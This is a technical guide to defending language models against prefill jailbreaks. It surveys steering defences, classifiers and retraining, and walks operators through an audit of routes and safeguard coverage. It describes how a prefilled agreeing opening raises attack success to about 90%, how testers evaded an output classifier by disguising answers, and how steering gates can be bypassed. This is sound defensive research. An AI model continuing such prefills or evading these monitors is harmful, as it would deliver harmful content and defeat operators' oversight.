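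*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the on-off gate with a correction calculated from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔPh

The matrix P reduces the activations of typical harmless requests to almost zero. The learned matrix Δ turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of that push. The correction should therefore be almost zero for a harmless request and large for a harmful one. The formula could apply at any token, so an operator has to check the implementation to see which positions it corrects and for how long.

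### How both methods did under a prefill

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested CAST, AlphaSteer and their own method, J-Anchor, on 572 harmful requests: 313 from StrongREJECT, 100 from AdvBench and 159 from HarmBench. The fixed prefill was the same short agreeing opening for every request. The deep prefill was the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer prepared for each request.

A classifier judged whether the text the model added was harmful. Each cell in the table gives the ASR on StrongREJECT, first with the fixed prefill and then with the 500-token prefill. The table includes two versions of Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), the defence by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues that rechecks an answer as the model writes it.

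| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no prefill | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None | 65.2% / 90.4% | 67.7% / 90.7% | 77.3% / 91.7% | 82.7% / 92.3% |
| Refusal vector, no gate | 42.8% / 87.5% | 5.8% / 67.7% | 82.8% / 91.1% | 85.6% / 93.9% |
| CAST | 53.4% / 86.9% | 36.1% / 92.7% | 74.1% / 89.5% | 59.1% / 77.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% / 89.8% | 43.1% / 90.4% | 56.9% / 85.6% | 83.1% / 93.6% |
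| ADA, keywords | 1.0% / 6.4% | 0.3% / 14.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| ADA, probe | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 8.9% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% / 0.3% | 3.8% / 11.5% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

With the fixed prefill, AlphaSteer helped considerably on Llama-3.1-8B but had no effect on Gemma-4-E4B. CAST lowered the ASR on all four models, but only to between 36% and 74%. With 500 tokens, neither method offered much protection. Across all three benchmarks, the ASR was 65% to 93% with CAST and 77% to 94% with AlphaSteer.

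In these failures, the steering may never have switched on, or it may have been too weak to change the answer. The success rates alone don't show which. But the refusal vector had no gate that could fail, and with the fixed prefill it still left an ASR of 33% to 88% across the three benchmarks on every model except Qwen3-8B. A faulty gate is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. Yang and colleagues had halved the vector's strength because at full strength the model refused too many harmless requests.

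### How J-Anchor restores refusal

Yang and colleagues measured a refusal signal and a harmfulness signal at each token. Both weakened during the prefill. By the end of it, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level. The refusal signal recovered more during the answer when an attack failed than when it succeeded.

To measure these signals, Yang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published earlier in 2026. The lens estimates how changing an activation would affect the words the model produces later. Yang and colleagues used it to find directions linked to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and one linked to words such as "illegal" and "harmful". They scaled the scores so that zero is the average for harmless requests and one unit is one standard deviation.

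J-Anchor then works in four steps:

1. It records the scores at the token that names the assistant's role, before any prefill.
2. At each of three layers, it takes the higher of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score. If the average of the three is above 0.75, the gate turns restoration on.
3. It sets a target for each refusal direction: z* = ρ × max(r, m). Here r is the recorded refusal score, m is the recorded harmfulness score, and ρ is 2 for Gemma and 3 for the other models.
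4. At each prefill token, it raises any refusal score that is below its target up to the target. While the model writes the rest of the answer, it does this only if the score also falls below the recorded value r.

For example, suppose one refusal direction has a recorded score of 2 and the harmfulness score is 1.5. With ρ = 3, the target is 6. J-Anchor adds 5.5 units to a prefill token with a score of 0.5. It adds nothing to a later token that the model wrote with a score of 4, because 4 is above the recorded 2. If the score then falls to 1, J-Anchor adds 5 units.

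The method uses the request to determine whether to steer, but it applies the steering to the answer. It also adjusts the steering strength at every token, whereas the basic formula keeps α constant.

Much of the benefit seems to come from this restoration rule rather than from the Jacobian lens. When Yang and colleagues applied a similar rule to an ordinary refusal direction, calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the ASR on StrongREJECT was at most 4.8% with the fixed prefill but reached 17.9% on Qwen3-8B with the deep prefill. However, they chose this variant's settings using the fixed-prefill results, which probably made the variant look better.

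Random directions were much less effective on three of the models, leaving an ASR of 35% to 50% with the fixed prefill. But on Gemma they reduced it to 0.3%, almost as low as with J-Anchor. Disturbing Gemma's activations in a random direction was enough to stop the harmful answers, so J-Anchor's result on Gemma is weak evidence that it works by restoring refusal.

### What J-Anchor costs and what the tests leave open

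A defence that refuses everything would also have an ASR of zero, so Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless requests from XSTest and OKTest, a similar dataset. Each cell gives the rate on XSTest, then on OKTest.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% / 22.0% | 4.0% / 11.0% | 6.0% / 11.7% | 12.0% / 22.7% |
| Refusal vector, no gate | 60.8% / 64.7% | 32.8% / 53.7% | 27.6% / 38.3% | 80.0% / 76.0% |
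| CAST | 6.8% / 21.0% | 4.4% / 11.3% | 6.4% / 13.0% | 16.8% / 27.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.0% / 22.7% | 2.4% / 8.7% | 46.0% / 43.7% | 17.6% / 25.7% |
| ADA, keywords | 40.8% / 47.7% | 25.6% / 20.3% | 48.0% / 38.7% | 37.6% / 41.7% |
| ADA, probe | 8.4% / 22.0% | 21.2% / 30.0% | 40.8% / 52.3% | 60.4% / 68.0% |
| J-Anchor | 7.6% / 23.3% | 5.6% / 11.7% | 6.4% / 17.0% | 16.0% / 26.7% |

J-Anchor added at most 5.3 percentage points to the over-refusal rate. With J-Anchor, accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems stayed within three points of the undefended model's. CAST's over-refusal rates were about as low as J-Anchor's, but it stopped far fewer attacks.

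The choice of judge affected some of these figures. With another language model as the judge, J-Anchor raised over-refusal on OKTest from 3.0% to 11.7% for Gemma. Under the same judge, J-Anchor's ASR was at most 2.5% with the fixed prefill and 9.4% with the deep one, so the protection doesn't depend on the original classifier.

The over-refusal tests used harmless requests without a prefill. J-Anchor also steers the prefill tokens, so the figures in the table may not apply when an operator prefills every answer with a JSON brace. That operator would need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests with that prefill.

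Yang and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. AlphaSteer has official settings for only one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, so they adapted the settings for the other three. The adapted settings may partly explain AlphaSteer's failure on Gemma, but not its 89.8% on Llama with the deep prefill. Yang and colleagues also used the same steering strength for CAST on every model, but set J-Anchor's ρ separately for each. An independent test would make the ranking more convincing.

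Research teams can get very different results from the same method. *AlphaSteer* reports that CAST reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems to 0%, because the gate misclassified the problems as harmful requests and the model refused them. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss. On GSM8K, one of the same problem sets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% with CAST and 84% without it.

J-Anchor also depends on the model detecting harm in the request before the prefill begins. In the earlier example, the user message just says "Create a playlist" and the forbidden topic appears only in the prefill. The recorded scores would probably be low, so the gate would stay off for the whole answer. The results don't cover this case because the harmful requests in these tests were all in the user message.

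### Can a prefill keep the gate from switching on?

In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues that some gates have an unavoidable blind spot. Mitra reported in a note added in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported, including its finding that such gates miss prefills. Mitra maintains that the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments.

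The argument concerns gates that compare an activation h with a reference set R of harmless activations. The gate turns steering on only when

align(h, R) < τ,

meaning that h resembles the harmless set less than some threshold τ. An attack that makes h resemble the set closely enough leaves steering off. Checking again at every token doesn't help if the activation continues to look harmless. This much follows from how the gate works.

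The argument shows only that the gate won't switch on if a prefill moves the activation into the harmless region. It doesn't establish that a prefill does this, a claim Mitra bases on measurements that the correction covers.

The failure also doesn't show that the gate stayed off. Mitra allows for two ways a defence could fail: the activation may look harmless, or the learned correction may push in the wrong direction, in which case the steering is on.

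The gate's position also matters. Mitra measures at the last token of the input, which is part of the prefill if there is one. J-Anchor's gate reads an earlier token, so a prefill can't make it miss a request it would otherwise flag. The argument may not apply to CAST either, because Mitra describes CAST's reference as harmless activations, whereas *C-ΔΘ* describes the condition vector as one that detects harmful content.

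The J-Anchor study gives independent evidence that CAST and AlphaSteer often fail under a prefill, but it doesn't show that they fail for the reason Mitra proposes.

### Steering towards harmless goals

Steering a model for purposes other than safety can weaken its refusals. Xiong and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it with vectors intended to make them answer harmless requests more readily or write valid JSON. The vectors worked as intended. For example, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But the steered models also answered harmful requests more often, even though the researchers had used only harmless data to make the vectors.

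Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering made the usual refusal openings less likely. Replacing a prefilled brace with a JSON steering vector may therefore weaken refusals in a similar way, so an operator who does this should repeat the refusal tests with the vector switched on.

### Who can use steering

Steering requires access to the model's activations, so model providers and operators who run their own models can use it, but customers of an ordinary hosted API can't. The experiments described above used open-weight models in research settings. They didn't include any production system that uses steering as a safeguard, so they can't show how one would handle a prefill.

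## Which safeguards cover the assistant's side of the conversation?

Steering needs access to the model's activations, but operators without that access can still cover the assistant's side of the conversation by stopping outsiders from writing in it or by running classifiers on the assistant's text. Anyone who controls the model can also interrupt an answer partway through or retrain the model to keep refusing.

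### Rules for incoming requests

The simplest rule is for the application's server to reject any outside request that ends with an assistant message. Deleting the message instead keeps badly written clients working, but an error is easier to notice and test. A server that deletes has to repeat the check, because a client can send several assistant messages in a row. It also has to remove fields that reopen the turn, such as vLLM's `continue_final_message`, or supply reasoning, such as DeepSeek's `reasoning_content`. Building a new request from only the fields the application needs is safer, because a list of forbidden fields goes out of date.

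This rule takes almost no compute to run and blocks every prefill a client sends as a message, whatever its wording. But the client can still invent earlier assistant messages.

To prevent that, the operator can keep the history on the server. The browser then sends only the new user message and a conversation ID, and the server checks that the ID belongs to that user before loading the stored messages. This adds storage and privacy obligations. An operator who doesn't want to store conversations can sign them instead. For each assistant message, the server calculates a code from a secret key and everything said so far, attaches it to the message, and checks it when the message comes back. Anthropic's check on returned thinking blocks is similar but covers only conversations that include those blocks. A valid signature proves where a message came from, but the message may still contain harmful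 text that the model wrote or copied from a web page.

Operators who run their own models should also refuse chat templates sent with a request and load only templates they have approved. They will then have to review a template each time a model update brings a new one.

Structured outputs can replace a prefill that was used only to produce JSON. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes two versions. JSON outputs restrict the answer to an object that matches the developer's schema, which describes the permitted fields. Strict tool use does the same for the arguments the model passes to a tool. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* lists support for Claude Haiku 4.5 from December 2025, so developers who still prefill that model can switch before they upgrade. Another way to get JSON is to force the model to call a tool, but this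 no longer works on every model. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, according to Anthropic's release notes.

A schema can affect refusals much as a prefilled brace does. If the software enforces the schema by ruling out every token that would break the format, the visible answer has to start with a brace, so the model can't open with an ordinary refusal. It can still refuse inside a text field, so it helps to include one for refusals. The operator should write the schema, because a caller who supplied one could use it to require fixed text in the answer.

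These rules don't cover text that the operator's own template inserts, because they act on the request before the template runs. In the support-ticket example, the customer's title arrives as a form field, and the operator's code puts it at the start of the answer. This would happen even if the server rejected every assistant message from the browser. Applying the rule just before the model runs would catch the title, but it would also block the operator's fixed brace. The better fix is to remove the outside text from the template. An operator who can't do that needs a safeguard that checks the finished sequence.

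### Screening the whole sequence before generation

For this kind of screening, the operator renders the conversation exactly as the model will receive it and passes the result to a classifier, which reads the prefill, any reasoning field, earlier turns, tool results and template text. An API customer can't see the provider's rendered sequence but can screen the full list of messages after any framework has finished changing it.

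Zhang and colleagues gave two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, harmful requests followed by the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Both models flagged at least 91% of these conversations on each of four benchmarks. This was a fairly easy test, because the requests were openly harmful and the harmful passages were long. A disguised request followed by a short agreeing opening would contain much less evidence of harm.

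The guards also raised false alarms. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% of the harmless answers and Granite Guardian flagged 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues checked each answer repeatedly as the model wrote it and counted a false alarm if any check flagged it.

Repeated checks are one reason long conversations cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a share f of harmless text and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

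1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless text it checks, a harmless conversation checked 40 times has a 3.9% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. The real figure is probably lower, because the checks cover mostly the same text and the classifier's errors tend to repeat. But if the classifier wrongly flags one early message, it may keep flagging the conversation after the user has changed the subject.

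A different problem is that a classifier may mistake quoted material for real abuse because the words are the same, for example when a moderator pastes in an abusive post to ask whether it breaks the rules. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes similar errors in classifiers that judge answers. Some flag a legitimate answer because of its topic, or because of a single word, such as "kill" in "kill the lights".

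An operator can reduce these errors by having the classifier judge only the newest text and use the rest as context. The prefill and any history that the client resends have to count as new text. Labeling quoted passages with their source may also help.

A classifier that checks the assistant's output may still miss part of a long answer or misjudge reasoning text. HaloGuard 2.0, an open-weight classifier from the company Astroware, was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. It scores longer answers in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, so it skips the middle of very long ones. Its training data contained no reasoning traces. Lenin and colleagues note that several hundred tokens of deliberation about a harmful request, ending in a refusal, differ from the finished answers in that data. A classifier like this could mistake such reasoning for harm.

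Screening a long sequence also takes time. Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter guard model took nearly half a second to process 10,000 tokens.

### Classifying the answer

Screening before generation can't check what the model then writes, so an operator also needs an output classifier. A whole-answer classifier runs only after the model has finished, so users either wait for the check or may read harmful text before it is done. A streaming classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

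With streaming, the classifier may also stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or react only after the user has seen harmful text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) criticises tools that judge unfinished answers with a classifier trained on complete ones. Its own classifier was trained on 29,000 examples with labels for individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be. This could suit prefills, because an agreeing opening is harmless in itself but makes a harmful continuation more likely.

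#### Why the classifier needs the prefill

In the earlier heavy metal example, the model continues the prefill "Heavy metal playlist:" with a list of song titles. A classifier that receives only the titles may not recognise the topic. Leaving out the prefill can also cause false positives. If the prefill is "An example of a message our filter should block:", the model might continue with an insult, which looks like abuse of the user when read alone.

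The operator should therefore join the prefill and the continuation and give the classifier the request as context. Joining them also helps when the continuation is very short. HaloGuard 2.0's English version flags an answer if one token has a harm score of at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The multilingual version needs three high-scoring tokens in a row, so it can't flag a continuation of one or two tokens scored without the prefill.

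Even when an output classifier receives the full text, its verdict may depend little on the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The classifier got only 13.9% of the pairs right. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of them and neither in 40.4%, so its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt. In its training data, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so it rarely needed the rest of the answer to classify them correctly.

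A classifier like that is close to a user-message safeguard, even though it receives the answer. Lenin and colleagues retrained a copy on matched answers and averaged its weights with the original's. This raised the average F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, from 72.8 to 83.6 across six benchmarks. However, in an earlier round, averaging lowered recall for harm that begins partway through an answer, from 72.6% for the retrained copy alone to 47.6% for the average of the two models.

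The released version still missed 19.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones. These figures come from the company's own tests on benchmarks chosen to be difficult, so the false-alarm rate on everyday traffic should be lower. The classifier took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it handled 64 answers at once on one H100 processor.

#### Anthropic's published figures

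Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its own classifiers, which cover requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that combines an input classifier with a streaming output classifier. The output classifier estimates at each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

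In later tests, people got around this output classifier by having the model disguise its answers so that they made sense only alongside the request. This was one reason *Constitutional Classifiers++* switched to an exchange classifier. The table compares the older design with three newer ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

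| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

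In the last system, a probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% more compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The exchange classifier's lower vulnerability rate supports giving a classifier both sides of the conversation. But the counts are small, and one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can't establish a precise rate. The attempts also covered jailbreaks in general, so the figures don't measure how often the classifier catches prefills. An operator with a broader policy, covering harassment or fraud for example, would probably get more false alarms, because ordinary conversations come closer to those topics.

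The software around the classifier can also fail. In tests of the 2025 system, one participant seemed to have found an attack that worked on every question, but the cause was an error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Even without such errors, a streaming classifier lets some harmful text out before it reacts. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of each answer on the most serious topics.

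### Rechecking the answer from inside the model

Any-Depth Alignment (ADA) uses the model's own refusal training to check an unfinished answer. Models learn to refuse immediately after the assistant header, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues found that reinserting this header partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, even after a long prefill.

The first variant, which they call rethinking, needs no training:

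1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the server makes a temporary copy of the conversation, including the unfinished answer.
2. It adds the assistant header to the end of the copy.
3. The model writes up to 20 more tokens there.
4. If these contain a refusal, the server stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and the original answer continues.

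The second variant replaces steps 3 and 4 with a probe. The model processes the inserted header once, and the probe classifies the activations at one of the header's tokens. If it detects harm, the server stops the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on harmless and harmful conversations from two public datasets. It was over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations from the same sources, much more accurate than a probe that read the answer's last token.

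The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B with the same 500-token prefills. The middle column gives the range across the four harmful benchmarks.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| ADA, rethinking | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| ADA, probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0% to 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6% to 99.6% | 8.6% |

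Rethinking depends on how well the model has learned to refuse. It restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% but worked less well on a DeepSeek model, while the probe stopped nearly every answer on that model. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning for other purposes, the probe still stopped over 99% of answers with a 100-token prefill.

The false-alarm figures are less certain, because both variants had much higher over-refusal rates on most models in the J-Anchor tests. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues counted only ADA's own flags, whereas the J-Anchor figures also include the model's ordinary refusals. Those refusals were too few to explain most of the gap. Operators should measure over-refusal on their own model before relying on either figure.

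A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is. If checks run only every 100 tokens, a shorter answer could finish before the first one. Where outsiders can supply a prefill, the first check should run directly after it.

The probe needs the model's activations, which hosted APIs normally don't provide. Rethinking doesn't need activations, but it requires adding text to an unfinished answer, so customers probably can't use it on an API that rejects prefills.

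### Training the model to keep refusing

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing one direction from a model's activations is often enough to stop it from refusing, even though several directions contribute. They retrain the model to refuse in several independent ways, so that if one fails, others still work.

Each round of training begins by finding a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse. The method then removes this direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from every activation h:

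h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. The model is trained to refuse 5,000 harmful requests again with those directions removed, so it has to find another way to refuse. Training on 4,700 harmless requests, without removing the directions, keeps its answers to those requests close to the original model's. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of harmful requests.

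The average attack success rate was 1.6% across six kinds of jailbreak that change only the prompt. Prefills were harder to resist. In Coalson and Hong's tests, which prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer, the average success rate across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

That average hides a large difference between models. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B answered harmfully at most 5.5% of the time, but Llama3-8B did so 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Llama3-8B also had the lowest ASR of the five on the prompt jailbreaks, at 0.5%, so good results on prompt jailbreaks don't show that a model can resist a prefill. Coalson and Hong conclude that "explicit prefilling-aware training may still be necessary for some models". One example is Qi and colleagues' method, which trains a model on harmful openings that turn into refusals.

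The retraining also made models more cautious. On 50 harmless XSTest prompts, the average share they answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. Most of the drop came from Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B, while Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more. The training data included other XSTest prompts, so the drop could be larger on unfamiliar ones. The retraining takes little compute compared with a model's original training, and updating only about 5% of the parameters worked about as well in two models. The tests didn't include reasoning models, which may refuse differently.

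### Which options suit whom

For most applications, the request rules should come first because they take little effort to implement and remove outside text from the assistant's turn rather than classifying it. An output classifier is the next most useful addition, since it can catch a harmful answer whatever caused it. ADA's probe and retraining make most sense for organisations that run their own models and need to accept prefills.

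| Safeguard | API customer | Operator of open weights | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject or delete trailing assistant messages | Yes, in the application's server | Yes, in front of the inference server | Yes, for all API customers |
| Keep or sign the history | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a service to customers |
| Approve chat templates | No, the provider controls them | Yes | Yes |
| Structured outputs | If the provider supports them | If the inference server supports them | Yes |
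| Screen the whole sequence | Only the messages, after any framework changes | Yes | Yes |
| Classify the answer with its prefill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ADA, rethinking | Only if the API continues partial answers | Yes | Yes |
| ADA, probe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fail-closed or prefill-specific training | No | Yes, with the skills and hardware to retrain | Yes |

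## What should an operator check in an existing safety stack?

Before adding safeguards, an operator should find out what text the existing ones cover and who can write the rest. The seven steps below do this in order, and each produces a record that later steps use and other people can check.

In this example, the support-ticket agent now lets customers add follow-up messages to a ticket and can search the company's help articles. The company still runs its own model, its only added classifier still checks the latest user message, and its code still copies the ticket's title into the start of the reply.

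### Step 1: list every route to the model

A route is a path by which text reaches a model, including any framework, router or gateway along the way. Teams usually know the main route well. The others are more likely to lack safeguards, because someone built them for testing, reporting or emergencies. The company's list might look like this:

| Route | Who can send text through it | Does the classifier run? |
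|---|---|---|
| Web form | Customers | Yes |
| Email that the company turns into tickets | Anyone who knows the address | Yes |
| Fallback to a hosted model when the server is busy | Customers and email senders | Yes |
| Nightly batch job that summarises old tickets again | Customers and email senders, through stored tickets | No |
| Compatibility endpoint for a reporting tool | Staff | No |
| Raw completion endpoint on the inference server | Anyone on the company network | No |
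| Internal page for trying out prompts | Developers | No |

The fallback model needs its own row because it may treat a prefill differently from the main model. Suppose the main model rejects prefills but the fallback is an older model that accepts them. When a request ending with an assistant message fails on the main model, the application sends it to the fallback, which continues the message.

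People forget routes, so the operator should compare the list with records of real traffic, such as the provider's usage export, the gateway's logs and the inference server's access log. The operator should also search the code for API keys and server addresses. If a key has traffic but isn't on the list, the list is missing a route.

The finished inventory lists the exact model and platform for each route, the framework version, the server's build and startup options, the chat template, and the person responsible.

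### Step 2: capture what the model receives

For each route, the operator captures the input as close to the model as possible. On a self-hosted server, that is the token sequence after the template has run, decoded with its control tokens visible. With a hosted API, it is the request as it leaves the last program the operator controls, after any framework has repaired it. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose middleware hooks, where outside code can enforce a policy. On platforms that have these hooks, they may be the easiest place to capture the input.

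Rendering the template separately on a developer's computer is less reliable, because the server may use a different template or different settings.

A tester can trace text by putting a different harmless word in each field. They could write "maple" in the ticket's title, "walnut" in the description and "cedar" in a help article, then search the captured sequence for all three. If "maple" comes after the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the title is part of the reply. If "cedar" appears inside a user turn, the software has given a tool result the user role.

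The operator should make several captures per route, because software may assemble a conversation differently as it goes on. These should include a follow-up message, a tool call, a retry after an error, a resumed answer, and a conversation long enough for the software to summarise it. *Prompt Injection Testing*, a list of tests from the security company AppSec Labs, includes checking whether summarisation keeps a planted instruction but discards the surrounding text that made it look harmless.

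The operator then divides each sequence into spans, which are stretches of text from a single source, and labels each span with everyone who can write it. The labels should include both attackers who can send queries to the model and those who can only change a resource it will read, such as a document or web page. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws this distinction in its report on attacks against AI systems.

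Every token should belong to a labelled span. If a sequence has 640 tokens and the spans add up to 636, the operator needs to find the other four, which may be an empty reasoning block that the template inserted.

The record from this step is a set of annotated captures, made with invented tickets so that it contains no customer data.

### Step 3: fill in a coverage table

The operator then enters the labels in a table with one row for each part of the sequence. The table below covers the web-form route and assumes the developer encodes the title as a JSON string. It leaves out the model's trained refusals, which apply to the whole sequence and are measured in step 5.

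| Part of the sequence | Possible writers | Safeguards that read it | Safeguards that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text | Operator | None | None |
| Earlier turns, stored on the server | Customer, model, operator's code | Classifier, for each customer message when it was new | Classifier, at that time |
| Latest user message | Customer, operator's code | Classifier | Classifier, which can block the request |
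| Tool results | Any employee who can edit a help article | None | None |
| Reasoning field | Model | None | None |
| **Trailing assistant text** | **Customer**, operator's code | **None** | JSON encoding, which keeps the title inside its field |
| Generated answer | Model | Format check | Format check, which discards invalid JSON |

The gap is in the row for trailing assistant text, which an outsider can write but no safeguard checks. JSON encoding doesn't close the gap because it leaves the title's words unchanged. The system text is also unchecked, but only the operator can write it.

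The title causes a smaller gap in the row for earlier turns. Each previous summary began with the title, so the stored history includes it every time the customer adds a message, and the classifier has never read it. Help articles are an exposure only if the company doesn't trust everyone who can edit them.

The format check in the last row does cover the answer, but it tests only the format, so a harmful summary in valid JSON would pass.

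Each entry in the third column should come from a test, because a statement such as "we screen customer input" may hold for a ticket's description but not its title. If the classifier lets operators block custom topics, the tester can block a harmless one, such as heavy metal music, and mention it in one span at a time. The company's classifier would stop a ticket that mentions heavy metal in its description but pass one that mentions it only in its title. If the classifier has no such setting, the operator can log the exact text the classifier receives.

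Each route needs its own table. The table for the nightly batch job would also list no safeguard for the latest user message, although the classifier may have checked the same ticket when it first arrived.

### Step 4: test acceptance with a harmless marker

Captures show what the software sends in normal use. The marker test shows what happens when someone else chooses the last message.

The tester sends the user message "Name a primary colour." followed by an assistant message containing only `{"colour": "`. The user hasn't asked for JSON, so a model that starts a new reply will probably just name a colour. A model that continues the assistant message will write something like `red"}`, closing the quotation mark and brace that the message opened.

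The tester also sends a control request without the marker and compares the input token counts, which many APIs report. This helps distinguish outcomes that look the same in the reply.

| Reply | Input tokens, compared with the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `red"}` | More | The turn stayed open and the model continued it |
| "Red." | More | The software closed the message and the model started again |
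| "Red." | The same | The software dropped the message |
| `{"colour": "red"}` | More | Either the service returned the marker with the continuation, or the model started again and copied the format |
| Error | Usually not reported | The software rejected the request |

For the fourth outcome, the operator has to look at the captured sequence. For an error, the operator needs to know which program returned it. If the error came from the model provider, the operator's own server forwarded the message, and the protection will disappear if the operator switches to a model that accepts prefills.

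The tester should use an ordinary customer's access, because an administrator may be able to reach endpoints that customers can't. On routes that accept a list of messages, the test needs a few variations:

- the marker with the fields that ask the server to continue a message
- the marker in the reasoning field, if the API has one
- two assistant messages in a row, in case a filter removes only the last

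Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, advises operators to check that the API layer validates message order. Customers can't send messages through the example company's web form, so the tester instead adds a message list to the form's request and confirms that the server ignores it.

The operator should run each variation several times on routes that pass through a router, since different providers may serve the same model. The operator can then turn the saved requests, replies, token counts and dates into an automated test with an expected outcome for every route. The test is needed in addition to the server's settings because a software update can weaken a setting, as happened when a later change to llama.cpp let callers override its startup option.

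### Step 5: measure the whole stack, with and without a prefill

A route that continues the marker may still be safe if the model refuses or another safeguard catches the answer. To test this, the operator needs an isolated copy of the system with the production model, template, classifiers and thresholds. The copy should have no working tools or customer data, and few people should have access to its output because some of it may be harmful. If the model is hosted, the operator should check the provider's rules on safety testing first.

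In the test, the operator sends harmful requests from a standard public benchmark and harmless ones from an over-refusal dataset, running each set once without a prefill and once with the same prefill for every request. The main prefill should be the opening the product already uses, here the JSON with an ordinary title. If outsiders can write free text in the prefill, the operator should also test the short standard opening from a published evaluation. The operator doesn't need to search for a more effective prefill, because the aim is to compare results with and without one. The results will therefore understate what a determined person could do. NIST similarly notes that evaluations in general may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

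The judge should assess the prefill and the continuation together for harmful content. Counting refusal phrases isn't enough, as Kwon's content checks showed. Someone should also read a sample by hand.

#### How many requests are enough

Suppose the stack gives no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%. For n trials:

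(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 200 trials it gives an upper bound of 1.5%, so a stack that passed all of them could still answer 150 of every 10,000 similar requests harmfully.

| Harmful requests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
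| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 200 raises the bound to 2.35%. Repeating requests doesn't lower the bound much. If the operator runs 20 requests ten times each, and each request either always fails or never does, the effective sample size is 20 and the bound is 14% even with no failures. The bound applies only to requests like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't cover kinds of disguised requests that the benchmark lacks.

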